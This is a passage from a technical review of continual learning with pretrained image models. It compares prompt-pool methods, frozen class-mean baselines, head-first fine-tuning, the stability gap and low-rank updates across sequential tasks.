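A prompt, in this field, is a small set of trainable vectors that the network processes along with the image. The backbone's own weights stay fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, brought the idea to continual learning with a method called L2P. In its CIFAR-100 version, L2P keeps a pool of ten prompts, each made of five vectors of 768 numbers. Every prompt also has a key, a single vector of 768 numbers that L2P uses to look it up. For each image, L2P takes four steps:

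1. It runs the image through the frozen ViT and keeps the final class token as the query.
2. It compares the query with all ten keys by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and picks the five closest prompts.
3. It puts the 25 vectors of these prompts in front of the image's own 197 and runs the frozen ViT again.
4. It averages the outputs at the 25 prompt positions, and the head classifies the result.

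Cross-entropy trains the chosen prompts and the head. Choosing a prompt is a discrete step, so the cross-entropy gradient cannot reach the keys. A separate loss term pulls each chosen key towards the query, and the keys settle near groups of similar images. The prompts and keys add 10 × 5 × 768 + 10 × 768 = 46,080 weights, about 0.05% of the network.

The prompt pool matters most when tasks are very different. On 5-datasets, a single prompt trained on every task in turn gave a final accuracy of 52.0% and 26.6 points of forgetting. A pool of 20 prompts, with a training rule that discouraged selecting frequently used ones, gave 81.1% and 4.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the tasks shared nearly all the prompts, so training on a later task could still overwrite what the prompts had stored from an earlier one.

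DualPrompt reduces this risk by giving each task its own prompt, alongside a general prompt that every task continues to train. In the configuration that Smith and colleagues describe, the general prompt has five vectors and enters the first two layers, and each task's prompt has 20 and enters layers three to five. During training, the experimenter knows the task, so the other tasks' prompts don't change. At test time, DualPrompt uses the task prompt whose key is closest to the image's query, so a wrong match gives the image another task's prompt.

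DualPrompt also attaches its prompts differently. In an attention layer, each vector produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one vector's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it takes in. (These keys are separate from the ones that select prompts.) DualPrompt places half of the prompt's vectors among the layer's keys and half among its values. The image's vectors can then take in information from the prompt, but the layer outputs no additional vectors. On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt scored 68.1% with this method and 65.0% when the prompt vectors joined the sequence as in L2P.

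*Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) criticises the lookup that both methods use. The keys of all tasks compete for each image, so tasks can interfere with one another, and the search takes more memory and computation as tasks are added.

CODA-Prompt blends prompts instead of choosing among them. For an image with query $q$, the prompt is

$$p = \sum_m \alpha_m P_m, \qquad \alpha_m = \cos(q \odot A_m,\; K_m)$$

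where $P_m$ is a prompt component and $K_m$ is its key. The vector $A_m$ contains one trainable number for each entry of the query, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, so a component can respond to some features and ignore others. Since the blend involves no yes-or-no choice, the cross-entropy gradient reaches the keys as well as the components.

CODA-Prompt uses 100 components in total. In a ten-task sequence, each task adds ten and freezes the earlier ones. Freezing alone doesn't protect the old tasks, because a new component with a non-zero weight for an old image still changes that image's prompt. Smith and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the components, their keys and their attention vectors towards right angles. On ten-task ImageNet-R, the full method scored 75.5%, compared with 74.6% without freezing and 70.7% without the penalty.

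Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods with plain LoRA on ImageNet-R, using the ViT version that had also trained on the smaller ImageNet. These are the final accuracies in percent:

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.1 | 69.3 | 65.6 |
| DualPrompt | 72.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| CODA-Prompt | 76.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.2 |

Plain LoRA has no lookup, yet it came within a point of CODA-Prompt on ten tasks and beat it on twenty. DualPrompt's identical scores for ten and twenty tasks look doubtful, because in Smith and colleagues' experiments its accuracy fell from 71.3% on ten tasks to 67.9% on twenty.

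### How much the frozen network supplies

The first papers on prompts included a frozen network as a baseline, and it scored badly. In the L2P experiments, Wang and colleagues froze the ViT and trained only a linear head on one CIFAR-100 task after another. Final accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 83.8% for L2P and 90.9% for fine-tuning the whole network on all the data together. In the DualPrompt experiments on ImageNet-R, a frozen network with a trained head scored 27.0%, and the full method scored 68.1%. These results suggest that the prompts contribute 66 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 41 on ImageNet-R.

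Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, replaced the trained head with a nearest-mean classifier. For each class $k$, they ran its training images $C_k$ through the frozen ViT and averaged the feature vectors $h(x)$:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{x \in C_k} h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert h(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

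The predicted class $\hat{y}$ of a test image is the one whose mean is closest to the image's features. This method uses no gradient descent and stores only 768 numbers per class. Adding a class adds a new mean without changing the old ones, so the final classifier doesn't depend on the order of the classes or how they are divided into tasks.

On Split CIFAR-100, this classifier scored 83.7%, almost the same as L2P. The frozen network with a trained head had scored 17.7%, so 66 points depended on how the head was built. The low score therefore reflected the recency bias of a head trained on one task after another, and was little evidence about the features. The class means scored 79.8% on 5-datasets, against 81.1% for L2P, and 55.6% on ImageNet-R, against 61.6%. On CORe50 they scored 83.2%, above both L2P's 78.3% and the 82.2% that Wang and colleagues had reported for training on all the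 data together.

Pelosin (2022) had raised similar doubts five months earlier in *Simpler is Better*, with a method that matches images to stored class prototypes and needs only kilobytes of memory. Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022) also found in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* that an algorithm that otherwise performed poorly could become competitive, or even the best, when every algorithm started from a pretrained model.

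Zhou and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using the ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k. Their frozen baseline, SimpleCIL, uses class means but compares them with the image by angle instead of distance. The last column shows a variant called APER, which trains small added layers (adapters) on the first task only. It joins the adapted and original features into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then freezes everything and uses class means. All figures are final accuracies in percent.

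| Sequence | Tasks | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt | Frozen class means | APER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| CUB-200 | 20 | 56.3 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 40 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 20 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| ObjectNet | 20 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| OmniBenchmark | 10 | 64.7 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
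| VTAB | 5 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

The frozen class means beat all three prompt methods on five of the seven sequences, by at least 13 points on CUB-200. On ImageNet-R, APER trained on only five of the 200 classes and still beat prompt methods that kept training through all 40 tasks.

The number of tasks favours the frozen baseline in this comparison, because the prompt methods usually lose accuracy as a sequence gets longer, while class means give the same result however the classes are divided into tasks. Implementation also affects accuracy. On ImageNet-R, L2P scored 59.2% in Zhou and colleagues' tests with 40 tasks. With ten tasks, it scored 61.6% in the DualPrompt paper and 69.3% in Smith and colleagues' tests, which attached the prompts the way DualPrompt does.

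The strongest evidence for prompts comes from ten-task ImageNet-R, where Smith and colleagues' CODA-Prompt scored 75.5% and Janson and colleagues' class means scored 55.6%. Some of this 20-point gap may come from the backbone, because CODA-Prompt used a ViT trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include all of those in ImageNet-R, while the class means used a version trained only on ImageNet-21k. Even so, adapting the features helps a lot with ImageNet-R's drawings and graffiti. On Split CIFAR-100, the same two methods scored 86.3% and 83.7%, so the frozen features account for nearly all of the accuracy there.

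Comparisons without class means can still make a method look misleadingly strong. Zhang and colleagues' plain LoRA scored 83.3% on CUB-200, below the 86.7% that class means from a frozen network scored in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The gap is approximate because the two groups used slightly different versions of the backbone, and Zhang and colleagues' results tables have no frozen-network row for a direct comparison.

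Better classifiers can also get more out of frozen features. In *RanPAC* (2023), McDonnell and colleagues multiply each feature vector by a fixed random matrix to make a much longer one and apply a simple nonlinear function. Write $h$ for the result. The method then keeps two running totals over all training images: the sum of $h$ for each class, which forms the columns of a matrix $C$, and the Gram matrix $G = \sum h h^\top$, which records how the entries of $h$ vary together. The head is

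$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Nearest-mean classification treats all directions in feature space alike. The inverse of $G$ reduces the influence of directions in which every image has large values, since these do little to separate the classes. Both totals are plain sums, so adding tasks one at a time gives exactly the same head as processing all the data at once. Like APER, RanPAC can first adapt the network on the first task.

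Later work has mostly developed this approach. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the ViT on the first task only and then freezes it. It adds a small layer trained to spread the class means evenly in feature space. The method came within 1.5 points of training on all the data together for CIFAR-100, and within 0.52 points for OmniBenchmark. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that continued updates may even degrade the features of a good pretrained model.

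The weaker baseline is still in use. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) includes a linear head trained in sequence on a frozen ViT, which ended at 23.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.3% on CUB-200. The training setting differs from the usual class-incremental one, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 81.3% and 86.7% from class means, but they greatly understate what the frozen features contain. L2P also remains a standard method for comparison, for example in *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), even though frozen class means matched or beat it on most of the sequences above.

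### What accuracy hides

All the comparisons above use accuracy. Anwar and colleagues define six finer measures based on the model's probabilities, including the rank score described earlier. Let $r$ be the rank of the correct class (1 if it is the most probable), $C$ the number of classes, $p_y$ the probability of the correct class and $p_{\max}$ the highest probability of any class. Each measure averages a score over the test images, and higher scores are better.

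The measures separate the two models in their earlier example, which both misclassify the same image. There are four classes, and the first is correct. Model A's probabilities are 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and model B's are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15:

| Measure | Score for one image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label rank | $1 - \frac{r-1}{C-1}$ | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | $1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln C}$ | 0.50 | 0 |
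| Reciprocal rank | $\frac{C-r}{(C-1)\,r}$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confusion margin | $1 + p_y - p_{\max}$ | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label confidence | $p_y$ | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | $1 - \frac{\min(-\ln p_y,\; \ln C)}{\ln C}$ | 0.47 | 0 |

The three rank measures penalise near misses by different amounts. With 100 classes, moving the correct class from first to second place lowers the score by 0.01 on the true-label rank, 0.15 on the log rank and 0.51 on the reciprocal rank. Normalised KL rescales the cross-entropy loss and is zero for any image whose correct class is no more probable than under a uniform guess.

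In Anwar and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment with a replay memory of 2,000 images, a class's accuracy was zero in 31 cases. In these cases, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.60 to 0.76 for true-label rank, 0.32 to 0.50 for confusion margin, 0.02 to 0.04 for normalised KL, and 0.00 to 0.01 for true-label confidence. The network had therefore stopped giving these classes any significant probability, although it still ranked them above many others.

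When $p_y$ is almost zero, the confusion margin reduces to $1 - p_{\max}$, so it mainly reflects how confident the model is in its wrong answer. Two classes can therefore have very different margins even if the model has forgotten both equally.

Anwar and colleagues also used the measures to guide replay, in one experiment giving images with lower scores more weight in the replay loss. Ordinary replay had a final accuracy of 36.3% and 53.2 points of forgetting, while weighting by log rank gave 37.0% and 51.9 points. They write that all the continuous measures beat the baseline, but three of the six ended with lower accuracy than ordinary replay. All six reduced forgetting. Weighting by accuracy itself also reduced it, but final accuracy dropped to 35.2%. Some of the reduction in forgetting therefore came from learning the new tasks less well.

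Larger gains came from changing which classes the network replayed most, based on how their scores had moved over recent epochs (passes through the training data). With a window of ten epochs, log rank raised final accuracy to 41.7% and cut forgetting to 44.5 points. With a window of three epochs, log rank still reached 41.1%, but the trend in accuracy gave only 34.8%, less than ordinary replay. A class's accuracy jumps as individual images cross from wrong to right, so its slope over three epochs is mostly noise. Log rank's advantage came from being continuous. The trend in the ordinary training loss, which is also continuous, worked just as well, reaching 41.1% over three epochs and the lowest forgetting of all over ten, at 43.7 points.

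## What a new, untrained output layer does to pretrained features

Fine-tuning on new classes normally starts with a good backbone and an output layer whose weights for those classes are random. The first predictions are therefore poor, and backpropagating their errors changes the backbone before the output layer has learned anything. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in a model small enough to analyse exactly, and then in experiments on real images.

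### The two-layer model

The model replaces the backbone with a single matrix $B$, which turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. The head is a vector $v$ of $k$ numbers, and the output is one number, $v^\top B x$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ lists the correct outputs, the squared loss and its gradient for the backbone are

$$L = \lVert X B^\top v - Y \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(X B^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

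(The paper's main text prints the gradient with the opposite sign, but its appendix has this version.) The gradient is the product of the head, the prediction errors and the training inputs, so it doubles if all the errors double, or if the head doubles while the errors stay the same. If the head already predicts every training output correctly, the backbone doesn't move. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values.

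A small example shows why this causes trouble. A network computes one feature from two input numbers, using pretrained weights $B = (0.6, 0.8)$. The correct output is exactly twice this feature, or $1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2$, so the pretrained feature is perfect for the task and the output layer only needs a weight of 2. In the training inputs, however, $x_2$ is always zero.

Training only the head on the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.2, gives $v = 1.2 / 0.6 = 2$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning everything from a head of zero also reaches 1.2 on that input, but it raises both the head and the first backbone weight, to 1.02 and 1.18. The second backbone weight stays at 0.8 because no training input involves it. For the input (0, 1), the model therefore outputs 1.02 × 0.8 = 0.81 instead of 1.6. Because the feature of (1, 0) has nearly doubled while the feature of (0, 1) has not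 changed, no single head value gives the correct output for both inputs.

The final values follow from the gradients. Call the first backbone weight $b$. The slope for $v$ is proportional to $b$, and the slope for $b$ is proportional to $v$, with the same error in both. With very small steps, $v^2 - b^2$ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, and the result depends on where the head starts:

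| Starting head | Final head | Final first weight | Output for (1, 0), correct 1.2 | Output for (0, 1), correct 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.60 |

A lower learning rate for the whole network wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Stopping early wouldn't help either, because the head increases steadily from 0 to 1.02 and the output for (0, 1) never exceeds 0.81.

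Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts from random values, fine-tuning has a positive error on shifted data at every moment of training. Their lower bound on that error rises with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one. If the head starts from the values that head-only training finds, the error is zero and stays zero, because every gradient is zero. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features. In that case, fine-tuning the whole network fits data like the training data better than head-only training does, because it can correct the features.

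### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways to adapt a pretrained network: fine-tuning everything, training only the head (linear probing), and training the head first and then everything, which they call LP-FT. They tested each network on images from the same source as its training images and on images from a different source. For example, one network trained on sketches of everyday objects and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. Another learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and was tested on brown bears and polar bears.

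The researchers used ResNet-50 backbones for most datasets and a ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, and chose learning rates without looking at the shifted images. The table gives mean accuracies in percent over six training datasets and ten sets of shifted images:

| Method | Same source | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

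Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible. The largest gap was on the sketches, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the shifted images, compared with 79.7% for head-only training and 80.7% for LP-FT. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to pick the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and head-only training averaged 67.1%.

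Head-only training lost its advantage when the pretrained features were worse. With a backbone ten points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals, while head-only training scored 66%.

To test the explanation, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's feature vector moved during fine-tuning. They summarise the result as 10 to 100 times less movement with LP-FT, though across their five datasets the ratio ranged from about 9 for satellite images to more than 1,000 for the sketches. However, the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy tended to be lower for LP-FT, and a lower learning rate moves features less regardless of the head, so the measurements don't separate the effect of the head from that of the learning rate.

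The linear model also predicts that features move more for images like the training images than for shifted ones. This held in nine of ten comparisons, but the difference was often small. On the animal categories, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a polar bear shares many input directions with one of a black bear, so its features move too, and real networks don't have the linear model's clean split between changed and unchanged directions.

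All of these experiments involve a single round of fine-tuning and measure how well the network recognises the new task's categories in unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues did not retest the pretraining task or train on a sequence of tasks. Smaller feature changes should help a network keep old abilities, but these results are not direct evidence that they do.

### How long to train the head first

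Freezing the backbone for the first few epochs was already well known before 2022 and is still used. *BiSSL* (Zakarias, Hansen and Tan, 2024) fits the new head on a frozen backbone before a preparatory stage that combines the pretraining task with the new one. *FACT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on a small, deliberately chosen set of labelled images, trains the head first and then the whole network or a LoRA. Zhang and colleagues freeze the backbone for 30 epochs in their continual fine-tuning experiments.

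Training the head for too long can also do harm. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, relate the movement of the features to the errors that remain when the backbone starts to train:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert \;\le\; c \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p_0 \rVert$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_T$ are an image's features before and after fine-tuning, $p_0$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at the start of fine-tuning, $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $c$ is a constant. Ren and colleagues call the average on the right the initial energy. The badly predicted tulip from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, contributes 1.33, and the well-predicted one contributes 0.13. The bound is loose and rests on approximations, but it explains the trade-off. A random head gives a high initial energy, so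 the features move far, while a fully trained head may give so little that the backbone hardly adapts to the new task.

Ren and colleagues varied the number of head-only epochs before full fine-tuning and recorded test accuracy on the new task, in percent:

| Pretraining and new task | No head training | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels, then flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
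| ImageNet with labels, then CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, then flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

It was usually best to stop training the head before it converged. For good features, the gain over the alternatives could be as small as a few tenths of a point. In the last row, training the head for 200 epochs lowered the score by 17 points. The energy account doesn't fully explain this drop, because the head still made large errors, reaching only 7% accuracy on its training images.

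Energy also doesn't measure direction. An untrained head's weights change direction quickly during the first steps, so they push the features one way and then another. Ren and colleagues showed the effect in a small network by fine-tuning it seven times, after different amounts of head training, and then combining every backbone with every head. Backbones that had started with an untrained or barely trained head worked badly with heads from other runs, but heads were largely interchangeable among the remaining runs.

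Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a network that has learned all but one of the features a task needs. They show that LP-FT, which trains the head first, does not reach zero test error in this setting. The head fitted to the frozen features gives them the wrong weights because it compensates for the missing one. Boursier and Flammarion instead keep the head fully fitted at every moment while the hidden layer changes much more slowly. An unused unit with tiny weights then turns towards the missing feature while the pretrained units stay almost fixed, because the same update rotates a short weight vector much further than a long one. The number of training examples this takes grows in proportion to the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the network already has. The proof assumes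 that the features are at right angles to one another.

### The stability gap

In class-incremental learning, each task adds untrained rows to the output layer beside the trained ones, so the poor start repeats every time. The first images of each new class produce large errors, as the badly predicted tulip did. Images from earlier tasks are like the shifted images in the two-layer model. They are missing or nearly missing from the new batches, and the old rows still fit the features as they were before the new task.

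De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested accuracy after every training step and found that old-task accuracy drops suddenly at the start of each new task, then partly recovers. They called this the "stability gap". In one experiment, a small ResNet learned 100 classes in 20 tasks with a replay memory and reached a final accuracy of 32.9%. Each earlier task's lowest accuracy at any point after the network had learned it averaged 0.5%, less than the 1% from guessing among all classes. Testing every 1,000 steps would have given 3.6% for that average.

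Their explanation divides the gradient into one part that serves the new task and another that protects the old ones. At the first step of a new task, the protective part is close to zero in most methods. In replay, the network has just converged on the old images, so the replayed ones produce almost no gradient. In Learning without Forgetting, the current network and the saved copy are still identical, so the penalty for disagreeing is zero. In EWC, the penalty is zero because the weights haven't yet left their old values. The new task therefore determines the first steps almost alone, and the protective part grows only after performance on the old tasks has dropped. Much of the old-task performance measured at the end of a task has been lost and relearned.

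This account doesn't require a new head, and the gap also occurs without one. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three tasks that used the same ten MNIST digit classes but rotated the images further each time. As the rotation between tasks rose from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. LwF and EWC also showed a gap when each task had a separate head, where old and new rows don't compete for probability.

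Later work still found drops after removing other suspected causes. *Chunking* (2023) found sudden drops even when all the portions of data came from the same distribution, and suggests that poor initial performance on new data leads to large gradients. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap with full replay, where the network keeps training on all the old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports sharp drops in agents that learn from rewards, even under joint training on all tasks so far. Even a perfect replay memory therefore doesn't remove the gap, and the path the weights take matters as well as the loss. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) accordingly changes the update rule and keeps the loss the same.

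### Better starting values for the new rows

An untrained head can still make the stability gap worse. Harun and Kanan (2023) tested this in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, using a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The network learned 365 types of scene in five groups of 73, with 600 training steps per group. Half of the images in every step came from earlier data, including ImageNet.

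They compared random output-layer rows with rows set to the average feature vector of each new class, after scaling every feature vector to length one. They also tried LoRA in the hidden layers. A combined method used the averaged rows, LoRA, softened labels, and frozen rows for the old classes. The stability gap is the average shortfall in old-class accuracy during training, as a fraction of the accuracy of a network trained on everything together. The plasticity gap is a similar shortfall on the new classes, relative to the best continual learner. Lower is better for both, and the accuracies are in percent.

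| Method | Stability gap | Plasticity gap | Final accuracy, ImageNet | Final accuracy, all 1,365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 0.028 | 0.393 | 76.1 | 67.7 |
| Training only the head, with replay | 0.026 | 0.494 | 76.1 | 67.9 |
| Class averages as new rows | 0.024 | 0.097 | 76.7 | 69.2 |
| LoRA | 0.018 | 0.316 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Combined method | 0.006 | 0.082 | 77.6 | 70.3 |
| Training on everything together | – | – | 77.6 | 70.7 |

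Better starting rows mostly helped the network learn the new classes. The plasticity gap fell by three quarters, while the stability gap fell only from 0.028 to 0.024. That change is small, given that the stability gap under ordinary replay averaged 0.020 over six other runs with different class orders. The combined method averaged 0.001 over those orders, so its advantage is much more certain. When the hidden layers were frozen and only the head was trained, accuracy on the old classes fell almost as much as under ordinary replay, so the head must have caused the drop.

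*A Good Start Matters* (Harun and Kanan, 2025) replaced class averages with the least-squares solution, the same kind of formula RanPAC uses for its head. This solution needs only the new images' features and no gradient steps. In one test with a frozen backbone, the training loss spiked at every new task with random rows but not with least-squares rows.

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, measured the head's share of the accuracy loss more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 with replay, then classified the test images with either its linear head or the nearest class mean, using the same backbone. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, accuracy on an old task fell by up to 54% of its previous value with the linear head, but by at most 14% with class means computed from all the training images. Changes in the backbone could therefore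 explain a fall of at most 14%.

For backbones pretrained on ImageNet, switching to class means cut the largest drop from 62% to 23% on aircraft models in ten tasks, but only from 21% to 15% on bird species. These class means came from ten stored images per old class, so they are less accurate than means from the full data.

Łapacz and colleagues also tried head-first training in a task sequence. At the start of each task, they froze the backbone and trained the new head for a few epochs, then trained both. Accuracy on the first task was no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the network started from random weights, and Kumar and colleagues predict a benefit only when the features are already good. With a small replay memory, the head-only epochs may also have biased the head towards the new classes before backbone training began.

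## Fine-tuning on four datasets in a row with low-rank updates

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues merged each task's LoRA update into the network, so the cap on the update's rank was the only protection for the old weights. They varied this rank on two networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and kept testing both on ImageNet while training them on four more datasets.

### Four datasets and two networks

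The networks learned four datasets in sequence, each covering one kind of object in fine detail. Cars came first, with 196 models and 8,144 training photographs, followed by Flowers, with 102 kinds and only about 1,000 training photographs. Aircraft came third, with 100 variants and 10,200 images in total, and Birds came last, with 200 species and 6,033 images. The setting is task-incremental with a separate head for each dataset, so an old task loses accuracy only because the backbone has changed.

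The ViT-B/16 started at 79.1% on ImageNet and the ResNet-50 at 80.0%. In the ViT, LoRA changed the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values of every attention layer. In the ResNet, it changed the last convolution of each block, which mixes the channels at a single position and is therefore an ordinary matrix. These layers hold about a quarter of the weights in each network. The rank doesn't affect how many weights can change, because even a rank-1 product $BA$ has an entry for every weight in the matrix.

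### Damage to tasks the network has not yet learned

As a baseline, the researchers trained the ViT's attention matrices on the four datasets with no cap on rank. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on each dataset just after training on it, alongside the accuracy of a fresh copy of the pretrained network trained on that dataset alone.

| Dataset | Learned in sequence | Learned directly | Difference |
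|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0 |
| Flowers | 86.1 | 90.3 | −4.2 |
| Aircraft | 30.0 | 58.6 | −28.6 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 73.7 | −36.9 |

After training on Cars and Flowers, the network could reach only about half the accuracy on Aircraft that it would have reached if fine-tuned on Aircraft directly. The forgetting measure doesn't capture this loss because even the best Aircraft score in the sequence was poor. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that the first two rounds of training had destroyed much of the pretrained knowledge that helps with aircraft.

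### Accuracy and forgetting at each rank

They then repeated the sequence with LoRA at several ranks. "Heads only" means a frozen backbone, and "no cap" means ordinary training of the same matrices. The figures are averages over four runs, with accuracy in percent and forgetting in percentage points.

| Update | ViT final accuracy | ViT forgetting | ResNet final accuracy | ResNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
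| Heads only | 62.4 | 0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Rank 1 | 70.7 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 25.0 |
| Rank 2 | 70.2 | 9.7 | 51.7 | 24.7 |
| Rank 4 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| Rank 6 | 67.3 | 14.2 | 51.5 | 26.0 |
| Rank 8 | 65.9 | 16.2 | – | – |
| Rank 16 | 62.1 | 20.8 | – | – |
| Rank 32 | 56.3 | 27.9 | – | – |
| No cap | 12.7 | 63.3 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

In the ViT, forgetting rose steadily with rank. Ranks 1 to 8 did better than training only the heads on a frozen backbone, but rank 16 did no better, and rank 32 did six points worse.

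Higher ranks did little to help the ViT learn. Its average accuracy just after learning, calculated by adding the forgotten points back to the final accuracy, was roughly 77% to 79% at every rank from 1 to 32. The ViT therefore learned these datasets about as well at rank 1 as at rank 32, and nearly all the difference in final accuracy came from forgetting.

The ResNet's forgetting, by contrast, stayed between 24.7 and 27.1 points at every rank from 1 to 7, and no version of LoRA matched the frozen backbone. This may be because LoRA changed a layer in every block, including the early blocks, where Moser and colleagues measured very high curvature in a ResNet-50. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues did not test this explanation.

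With the datasets in the order Aircraft, Birds, Flowers, Cars, the ViT again forgot more at higher ranks, from 6.5 points at rank 1 to 22.3 at rank 32. The ResNet improved slightly as rank increased, from 54.4% to 57.0%. There is therefore strong evidence that a low rank helps the ViT, but the ResNet showed no such benefit over the narrow range of ranks tested.

Adding Learning without Forgetting reduced forgetting at every rank, but the network still forgot less at low ranks. At rank 1, the combination raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points after the network learned Cars.

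To measure how much of the damage was in the features, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to the final ViT on all the training data, with the classes of all tasks as options. It scored 70.3% at rank 1 and 61.1% at rank 32, compared with 70.7% and 56.3% for the original heads. Refitting raised accuracy at rank 32 by about five points but left it nine points below rank 1, so most of the extra loss at high rank was in the backbone. ImageNet accuracy ended at 70.9% for rank 1 and 49.8% for rank 32.

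The networks kept some of what they had learned from earlier datasets after training on others. In a longer sequence, they trained on half of each dataset, then went through all four again with the other half. The ViT's accuracy on Aircraft rose from about 45% after the first visit to about 52% after the second. A variant used 80% of the car images on the first visit and 20% on the second, with training on flowers, aircraft and birds in between. Accuracy on Cars reached about 70% on the second visit, compared with only about 40% when the 20% share came first.

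### Contextual forgetting

Average accuracy over the 1,000 ImageNet classes doesn't show which classes the network forgot. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained the pretrained ViT directly on Cars at rank 32, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7%, and counted the new mistakes in each class. "Sports car" had the most, and grilles, tow trucks, convertibles, minivans, limousines and pickups were also in the top 20. When they trained the network on Aircraft instead, "airliner" had the most new mistakes. They call this pattern contextual forgetting, meaning that the network forgets most about the things that resemble the new task.

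They checked this with Wu-Palmer similarity, which scores how close two words are in a tree of meanings. By this score, ImageNet's class names form two groups, one closer to "car" than the other. The new mistakes were mainly in the closer group, with a small extra peak among the names closest to "car".

The gradient formulas predict something like this, because the features of a sports car overlap heavily with those of the photographs in Cars. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that training on Cars moves the features of car-like images furthest, while the ImageNet head is still fitted to the old features. The network might even separate sports cars from convertibles better than before, but in a way the old head can't use. They did not refit the ImageNet head class by class to test this. Refitting recovered only part of the average loss over the whole sequence, so a mismatched head is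 unlikely to be the full explanation.

They found no contextual forgetting in the ResNet. Even at rank 1, its ImageNet accuracy fell 20 points to 60% after Cars, and the new mistakes were spread roughly evenly across the classes. The comparison with the ViT is not like-for-like, because damage that large and general could hide an additional effect on cars. If contextual forgetting occurs in ViTs more widely, it suggests an efficient form of replay, in which a network learning Cars is trained on stored images of sports cars and trucks more often than on images of other classes.

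### Rank and update size

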